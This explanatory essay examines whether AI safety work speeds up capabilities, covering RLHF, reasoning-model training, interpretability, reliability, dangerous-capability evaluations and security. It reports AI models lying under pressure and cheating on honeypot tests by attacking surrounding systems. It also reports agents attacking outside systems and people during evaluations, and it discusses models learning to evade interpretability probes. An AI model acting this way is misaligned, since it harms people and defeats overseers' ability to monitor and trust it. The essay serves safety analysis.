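How much RLHF research accelerated AI depends partly on whether another technique would have worked as well. The obvious candidate is training models only to imitate good examples, which is the first step of RLHF. Christiano points out that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, was only modestly worse than text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. But this comparison understates the value of human feedback because, according to another comment on Christiano's post, OpenAI had trained the earlier model on outputs that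 human reviewers rated highly. The two models may also have differed in their original training data.

InstructGPT provides a cleaner test because Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time. Models that OpenAI trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, beat the demonstration model only 30 and 27 percent of the time. The full method was therefore better than the alternatives available in 2022. But we can't infer from preference rates how many customers OpenAI would have lost with the second-best model.

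Oliver later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot from early 2023, as evidence that companies needed RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable", and one outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Other commenters blamed poor training data. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, although neither model is thought to have been trained with reinforcement learning. So even if Microsoft did not use RLHF, Sydney's behavior does not show that a good chatbot requires it.

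The other possibility is that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. The evidence that this would have happened eventually is stronger than the evidence that it would have happened just as soon. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation, so more than one team had the idea. Christiano adds that John Schulman's team, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Oliver doesn't count Schulman as independent, because concern for safety motivated Schulman too. Oliver also notes that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

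Christiano's own history supports Oliver on timing. If most researchers thought the method impractical in 2017, a successful demonstration probably brought it forward.

One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if RLHF was inevitable, and did harm by advancing capabilities if it wasn't. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

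By the same reasoning, if others would have built RLHF two years later, its safety benefit is limited to what alignment researchers did with those two years. Christiano concedes that they did less than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of this work didn't go well even on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have studied problems suited to smaller models while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

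### Rewards that need no human judge

Since then, capability researchers have adapted RLHF into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model. The reward comes from a program that checks whether the model's answer is right, such as by comparing it with the known solution, running tests on computer code or verifying a mathematical proof. Developers have used this training to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

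This looks like safety work being reused to improve capability, but reasoning models also drew on other research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to work on prompting models to show their working, taking the most common answer from several attempts, and training models on their own successful solutions. None of this required human preferences, and game-playing programs had long learned from automatic rewards. RLHF gave developers a tested way to apply reinforcement learning to language models, which probably saved them time, but it's harder to argue that they would never have found a way without it.

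In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. A model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, which replaces some of the human comparisons. The effect on capabilities depends on the principles. A rule against helping to build weapons does little for a model's general ability, while a rule in favour of complete and accurate answers makes a better product. A developer who cares only about the product can delete the weapons rule and keep using the method.

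### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

Researchers have tried to distinguish new abilities from easier access to existing ones by letting models answer the same question many times. The measure "pass@k" is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its expected pass@1 is 2 percent, and its expected pass@128 is about 92 percent. If training then raises its chance on the first problem to 60 percent and cuts its chance on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 30 percent while pass@128 falls to 50 percent. The model is now more likely, on average, to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

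Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

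An original model might have reached some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its written reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound throughout. They conclude that current training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not add new ones. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did expand what a model could solve.

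Only the developers know exactly what text these models originally learned from, so it's hard to say what counts as new for them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

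On problems of up to 10 operations, the training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42 percent. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model still solved occasionally. The model also needed some earlier exposure to the subject matter. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach it a new type of story problem that made up 0.1 percent or less of the original training data, but 1 percent was enough. Both sides of the debate may therefore be right about the problems they studied, although results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

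*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the individual steps of a solution more reliable. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it will succeed about 12 percent of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

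Other experiments suggest that practising the steps separately isn't enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised only separate skills learned to combine them less well than models that practised combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained some models on chains of two problems, then tested models on chains of three. Training on chains of two raised average accuracy from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. Because these figures are averages over eight attempts, they don't show whether the models gained a new ability or used an existing one more reliably.

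*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) provides more direct evidence of recombination. The study used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and build solutions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

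In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model has to change to get these gains, using a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from a competition for strong school mathematicians. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

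The original model clearly had most of what it needed, but the 4 percent figure could understate what reinforcement learning added. Each substitution changes everything the model writes afterwards, and the solutions with substitutions were nearly twice as long as the original ones. The few choices that reinforcement learning changed could be the difficult ones, such as when to check a result. The original model also couldn't have made these choices alone, since the trained model had to supply them wherever the two disagreed.

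Pass@k can also understate the importance of easier access. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Running tests on 256 programs is easy, but nobody can try 256 business strategies or medical treatments and keep the best one. For tasks like these, a model that succeeds on the first attempt is more capable in practice, even if the original model could find the same solution given enough attempts.

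## Does interpretability research advance capabilities?

RLHF changes a model's behavior without anyone needing to know how the model produces it. Interpretability researchers try to find out how. Many of them hope to catch a model that deceives its developers, since such a model might behave well in every test. But engineers usually build better machines once they understand the ones they have, so capability researchers could also benefit from interpretability findings.

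### Finding features and circuits

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name, such as "this text is in Chinese". They also look for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a step of computation.

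Researchers can train a probe to find a feature they already have in mind. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether, for example, a claim is false. A sparse autoencoder can find features nobody specified in advance. It learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each list of the model's internal numbers from just a few of those features. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released sparse autoencoders for seven of its models. For one model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder reconstructs it using only 50 or 100 of about 64,000 features.

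A feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers test their findings by intervening. They delete or replace parts of a model to see which ones a computation depends on, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running, which they call steering:

new internal state = old internal state + α × direction of the feature

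A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The Qwen Team used this method on a model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. A Chinese-language feature was highly active, and when the team suppressed it, the model stayed in English.

This is already a small improvement to a product. *On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, suggests a larger one. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers said its behaviour felt "off". Better interpretability tools might have let OpenAI find what caused that impression.

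Interpretability could also make models cheaper to build and test. The Qwen Team uses features to spot benchmark questions that test the same skill, so developers can run fewer of them. Model designers who know which circuits matter can look for a cheaper architecture that still supports them.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The best documented case of interpretability informing an architecture began when Anthropic researchers studied circuits called induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears. The researchers argued that such circuits explain most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have attention layers that compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

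State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, which takes much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two tests based on the induction-head research. In the induction test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it saw a series like "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to answer "2". Existing state space models did poorly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they had trouble remembering what followed a particular event and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both.

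The table gives their results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction test | Associative recall test | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
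| Attention (Transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 alone closed most of the gap between state space models and the Transformer. But the older Gated State Spaces design, with two attention layers added, also beat the Transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. A developer willing to combine state space and attention layers would therefore have got nearly all of the benefit without H3.

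Fu and colleagues credit the induction-head research for their tests, but say that the layer itself was inspired by earlier work on state space models and on a form of attention that needs less compute. *Zoology* (2023) traces associative recall to psychological models of memory and to neural network research from decades before the Transformer. Interpretability research added a reason to think that this old test mattered for language.

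*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) built on H3, made the tests harder and used them to choose between designs. Designs that did better on the tests also did better on ordinary text, which suggests that researchers can screen designs on tiny models before training large ones. The resulting design, Hyena, matched a Transformer of 355 million parameters with about 20 percent less training computation, though at a smaller size it saved almost nothing. It was 100 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

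The paper credits interpretability mainly with the tests. The Stanford lab Hazy Research gives it more credit in its announcement, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which lists "mechanistic understanding of Transformers" among the advances without which the work would not have been possible. The announcement also lists research on long sequences and on the mathematical operation that Hyena uses in place of attention.

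Nobody had shown that either design could compete at the frontier. Fu and colleagues tested H3 hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and Poli and colleagues tested Hyena language models with fewer than a billion. GPT-3 already had 175 billion. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, treats the two papers as a real example of the problem but predicts that they will probably not bring powerful AI much closer. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but none of those advances had lasted as models grew.

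That verdict may have been premature. Mamba, an influential state space design from late 2023, adapted the H3 layer, and leading companies rarely publish enough about their architectures for outsiders to tell what they borrowed. If Hyena's 20 percent compute saving had carried over to the largest models, it would have been useful but not transformative, equal to about four months of growth for a developer whose computing budget doubles every year.

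### Training on internal signals

More recent work uses interpretability during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to invent fewer facts.

1. The model answers a question. One probe locates the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. The model reconsiders each suspicious claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
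3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that checked claims by searching the web. Using the probes to score 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,000.

The full system cut the model's false claims by 58 percent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model inventing less in the first place. Another 13 came from its corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without training it, cut false claims by roughly 31 percent. Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the final results,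 although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

The method barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. The largest change was a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The method therefore passes the check that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for capability externalities, but an assistant that invents fewer facts is still a better product. Prasad and colleagues also want to use the technique to reduce wordiness in code and reasoning, which would make models cheaper to run.

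The Qwen Team also used features in fine-tuning, penalising the model for activating features of the wrong language. The team wanted to train the model not to repeat itself endlessly, but this fault was too rare to provide many training examples, so it produced bad examples by strengthening repetition features. The team reports that these methods reduced both faults. It also used the same autoencoders to detect toxic text and create safety training data. So a company that builds leading open models is already using one set of interpretability tools for both safety and product quality.

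Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has a more ambitious plan. In the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Thomas McGrath gives the example of training a model on arithmetic written in pirate style. Normally, the model would get better at arithmetic and start talking like a pirate. McGrath wants to break each training update into features, so that developers can keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate style. Blocking the pirate feature fails because the model learns the style another way, but he says that other algorithms work. He expects the approach to help with alignment and to let models learn more from fewer examples, which would be a general capability gain.

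The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion when it announced this plan. McGrath says the company is not trying to build a general superintelligence or to start recursive self-improvement.

### Can developers train with a tool and still trust it?

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. The probe would detect no deception in either case. One critic in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* expects such training to eventually degrade any interpretability technique.

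Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could then raise its score only by changing what it wrote, since changing its internal states had no effect on the frozen copy. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the new model as on the old one. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change this result.

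In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared training with a probe to training with an ordinary text classifier. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, generated five responses to each prompt, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic response to the most toxic. The share of toxic answers fell from 23 to 14 percent when they used a probe to pick the responses, and to 11 percent when they used the classifier.

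They then trained new probes on each model and measured how well these separated toxic responses from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new probes scored 0.93 on the model trained with a probe and 0.77 on the model trained with the classifier, so training on internal signals had interfered less with later inspection than training on outputs. But this was a single run on a small model, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 14 and 11 percent is three responses. Toxicity is also visible in the text, unlike many lies. Wehner and Fritz cite another experiment in which training against lie detectors produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others.

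*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues for studying training methods that use a model's internals before rejecting them. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and the author sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of outputs but forbid measures of internals. The author is less worried about training against a fixed probe, a tool that reads the model's internal states, than about retraining the probe about every hundred steps, which may leave the model with internal states that probes can't easily read. One commenter adds that a reward model with a simple final layer is itself a kind of probe, which would mean that developers who used RLHF have been doing something similar for years.

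Another commenter replies that order matters, because developers who have trained on a model's outputs can still check its internals for hidden misbehaviour, but may have nothing left to check once they train on the internals. The same commenter expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody proves that it causes concealment, and thinks companies should first have to prove that it doesn't.

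McGrath suggests, as a compromise, training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a final inspection can be slow and use much more. He concedes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too.

If the critics are right, this kind of spillover is worse than the ones in the economic models, because capability researchers who use an interpretability tool in training might make it less useful for safety. In those models, clean knowledge stays just as useful after a dirty-technology firm borrows it.

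### Whether to publish

Researchers who want to restrict publication point to the number of people who would use the results for capabilities. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter argues that capability research is easier than alignment research and has more people working on it, so a general insight into how models work will mostly serve capabilities. The commenter would prefer research on what models value, because those findings are less useful outside alignment.

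One reply to this argument is that a discovery could help alignment more than capabilities even if far more people use it for capabilities. Another way to improve a model may add little if capability researchers already have many, while a first workable method could matter enormously to alignment researchers if they have none.

Supporters of open publication also think that secrecy would slow the field. Another researcher places a very high value on a thriving academic field and says that barriers to sharing work would damage it. This researcher also welcomes capability researchers who switch to interpretability, since their previous work probably did less for alignment. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* would withhold a result only if its author strongly suspects that it advances capabilities, and would apply that rule to any kind of research.

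In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think it should all stay public indefinitely. He favours sharing results within a network of people who promise not to use them to advance the frontier. That would protect some of the benefits of collaboration but exclude outsiders who might find mistakes or put the work to good use.

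### If interpretability succeeds

The evidence so far favors publishing interpretability research. Interpretability has helped researchers design and train models, but the measured gains are modest and mostly come from small models. But its contribution to safety has also been weak. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says its author knows of no lie detector worth trusting and describes companies' use of interpretability in safety assessments as experimental. Capability gains may have been small because the tools aren't very good yet, and tools good enough to reveal a deceptive plan might also reveal why a model fails at mathematics.

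A run of failures is also weak evidence against rare successes. Most structures that researchers add to neural networks stop helping as models grow, but a few, such as attention, became standard. If each architecture inspired by interpretability had a 10 percent chance of lasting, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that twenty in a row would fail, and the next might be as important as attention.

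Success in interpretability would also change who pays for the research. In Acemoglu's models, innovators move towards whatever has the most customers, which is known as the market size effect. Every developer could use a cheap tool that improves training, but few have a commercial reason to buy a slow, thorough inspection that might delay a release. As interpretability becomes more useful, commercial funding is therefore likely to favour the tools that most improve capabilities, unless funders or regulators create demand for inspection.

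## Do reliability, evaluation and security work advance capabilities?

Customers already pay for AI systems that make fewer mistakes, so funders don't need to create demand for reliability research. Evaluation and security work is less obviously commercial, but OpenAI, for example, will not release its most powerful models until they meet its testing and security requirements. All three kinds of work can therefore advance capabilities even if capability researchers never reuse the methods.

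### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Reliability research often aims for truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, because a more accurate system is more useful for almost any purpose, good or bad. Honesty means saying what the system internally represents as true, so a system can be honest but wrong, or have the right answer and lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between dishonesty, which is stating something the system assesses as false, and incompetence, which is stating a falsehood it assesses as true.

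Some evidence suggests that honesty doesn't simply come with greater capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure despite scoring well on truthfulness tests. Simple methods, such as adjusting a model's internal representations, made models more honest. The researchers also found that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy instead, so a funder who rewards progress on those tests may be paying for capability.

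But honesty alone may not be enough. Researchers often can't tell what a model believes, and without knowing that they have no working definition of a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that a system could change its beliefs before stating a falsehood and so remain technically honest. A standard that also required accuracy would close this loophole, but developers would have to improve a capability to meet it.

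Calibration makes a system easier to use without making it right more often. Suppose an assistant answers 100 legal questions and gets 80 right. If it sounds equally confident about all of them, a lawyer has to check all 100. If it instead marks 60 answers as certain, all of them correct, and the other 40 as 50% likely to be right, she can check just those 40, even though the assistant still gets 80 right. Calibration is therefore separable from capability if capability means what the system can do, but not if it means what a person can get done with it.

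### Reliability over many steps

An AI agent that fixes a program may have to read files, edit them and run tests, and it can make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent of the time with 99.9 percent accuracy.

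Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate:

longest task in steps = ln(required success rate) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
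| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth makes the longest task it can complete about ten times as long. But on a benchmark of short questions, going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the score by less than one point, so a researcher who used such a benchmark to check for capability externalities would find almost none.

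The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that agents never correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent success within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

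Agents can complete longer tasks if they correct their own errors. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors can complete tasks of the same length as an agent that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Research on detecting errors can therefore extend what agents can do as much as research on avoiding them.

Researchers disagree about whether real agents fail at a constant rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord showed that a constant failure rate per minute of human work explained METR's data well. A constant rate would mean the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*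 (2025) that they are a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data of this kind can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has 99 percent accuracy per step on half its tasks and 90 percent on the other half. It gets through the first ten steps in 63 percent of all tasks, and through the next ten in 75 percent of the tasks that remain. It seems to improve only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Running the same tasks repeatedly can distinguish real improvement from this effect. In either case, an agent that makes fewer errors can complete longer tasks, but the tenfold gain in the table is a simplification.

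*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. Among other things, it compares how often agents succeed at least once in several attempts with how often they succeed every time. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but it will succeed all five times only 33 percent of the time. The second figure matters more to a business that needs the right result every day, so extra funding for reliability could bring forward uses that better raw performance alone would not.

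How much this matters for risk depends on which failures the research prevents. An agent can fail by stopping or by doing damage. The agent with 99 percent accuracy over 100 steps fails 63 percent of the time. If half of those failures do damage, about 32 percent of its tasks end in damage. Training it to stop and ask for help in nine out of ten of those cases cuts that to about 3 percent. The agent still completes only 37 percent of its tasks, so the training makes it safer without enabling it to carry out longer ones. Its owner may then trust it with riskier work, a rebound effect, but a criminal gains nothing from an agent that stops more often.

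### Tests as targets

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called Zero Energy, which simulates a company's computer network with strong security and no way in built on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Governments and companies can use such results to decide which systems need better protection.

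However, such a test includes a task, an environment for the model to act in, and a way to check whether the model succeeded, which are the same three things a developer needs for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer with a copy of the test could run its model on it thousands of times and reward each successful attack. Without training on the test, the developer could also use it to compare several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score.

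The documented cases are milder than this. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned about contamination, where a model has already encountered test material in training. Contamination can happen by accident when developers collect text from the internet, so a published test can become training material whatever its designers intended. The concern therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI trained Astra to pass.

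Developers have also deliberately used evaluators' findings in training to improve safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said AISI had given it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI trained its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, and it used AISI's methods of bypassing its monitoring to measure improvements. Training a classifier to recognise attacks doesn't in itself make the underlying model better at attacking.

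Improving a model's score is usually safer when the test measures what the model chooses to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from another cyber evaluation to build "honeypots", which gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Training a model to do well on such a test should reduce harm, unless the model only learns to recognise when it is being tested.

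Evaluators can also advance capabilities when they try to get the best performance from a model. A test that uses a crude agent may miss a danger that a criminal with better software would find. To measure the true limit, evaluators would have to build the best agent they could, which is capability research. AISI has often stopped short of this. In the tests described in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI used a simple agent and capped the amount of text a model could process per task. The cap made results comparable over time, but AISI says it understates what models can do. Evaluators who want to avoid improving agents have to accept such underestimates.

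Other precautions have smaller drawbacks. Evaluators can keep the tasks and scoring programs private and give developers only the results, although a developer usually needs more detail to fix a safeguard. They can also replace old tasks with new ones, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. Both precautions limit the test's use in training and keep it useful as a measurement. Tools are harder to restrict because software that runs agents and scores their work is equally useful to evaluators and capability researchers. AISI publicly released parts of its evaluation software in June 2026.

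A single test is probably of little use as training material. Zero Energy covers one network and one goal, and a model trained on it alone might learn that network without becoming much better at attacking others. Its design could be more useful, since a developer could use it to generate many similar networks. Tests also quickly become too easy. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, which would also be a more useful target for developers whose models can already solve the old one.

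Running a test can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents in one took actions against real people that their task didn't require. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during each test. These changes protect outsiders, but they don't stop a developer from using the test as a target for improving a model.

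### Protecting models and finding software flaws

"Security research" can mean protecting AI models from theft or using AI to find flaws in other software. Protection from theft slows the spread of capabilities, because intruders who can't copy a model's parameters have to train a comparable model themselves or wait until somebody releases one. The techniques used to prevent theft mostly restrict access to computers and don't make any model more capable.

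Preventing the theft of closed models delays access to their capabilities until open models catch up. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is shrinking, since it was six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who stole every new closed model would keep up with its developer, while someone who relied on open models would remain several months behind.

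Protection can still encourage capability research indirectly, through investment. A company earns more from a model that its competitors can't copy, which gives it more reason to pay for the next one. Patents encourage invention in the same way.

Using AI to find software flaws is much more closely tied to capability, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Both have to work out how a program behaves and where it breaks before they can exploit or repair the flaw. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that advances in these skills can strengthen defences and also enable faster, larger attacks.

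In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent success was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models it tested after that were well ahead of both trends. The estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the exact rate is uncertain.

One of AISI's earlier simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network. Small improvements in reliability probably matter here, because an agent with 95 percent accuracy per step would complete all 32 steps about 19 percent of the time, and one with 99 percent accuracy about 72 percent of the time. In AISI's tests in spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Research that makes agents more dependable at ordinary office work could raise that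 success rate without anyone working on cyberattacks.

Zero Energy was harder, yet GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that these runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not observed in its earlier simulations. These are general research skills, so training models to find flaws may also make them better at other technical work.

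The test can't show how often the models would succeed against a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models better access to it than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. But AISI considers its findings a conservative estimate, since more computing power or a better agent could improve the results.

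Even so, AI that finds flaws can be a net benefit if defenders use it first and act on what it finds. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have similar skills during 2027. Protecting such models from theft and restricting access to them could therefore give defenders a head start, probably of months.

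Security work also involves fixing flaws and getting the fixes to users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger. The delay left users exposed for months. A funder who wants to help defenders more than attackers might therefore do better to pay for faster repairs and updates than for better ways of finding flaws.

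### OpenAI's Astra

Security work can also advance capabilities through the permission route, as with OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents attacked another organisation's systems during a test.

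OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer. Meanwhile, it isolated risky work from the internet, tested its defences and expanded its monitoring of the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on August 28, with new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

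OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its security work uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On a fixed budget, that leaves about 17 percent less computing power for the work itself. OpenAI also reports great cost and delays to its research from the security work. Taken alone, these burdens are a safety tax and would slow capability research.

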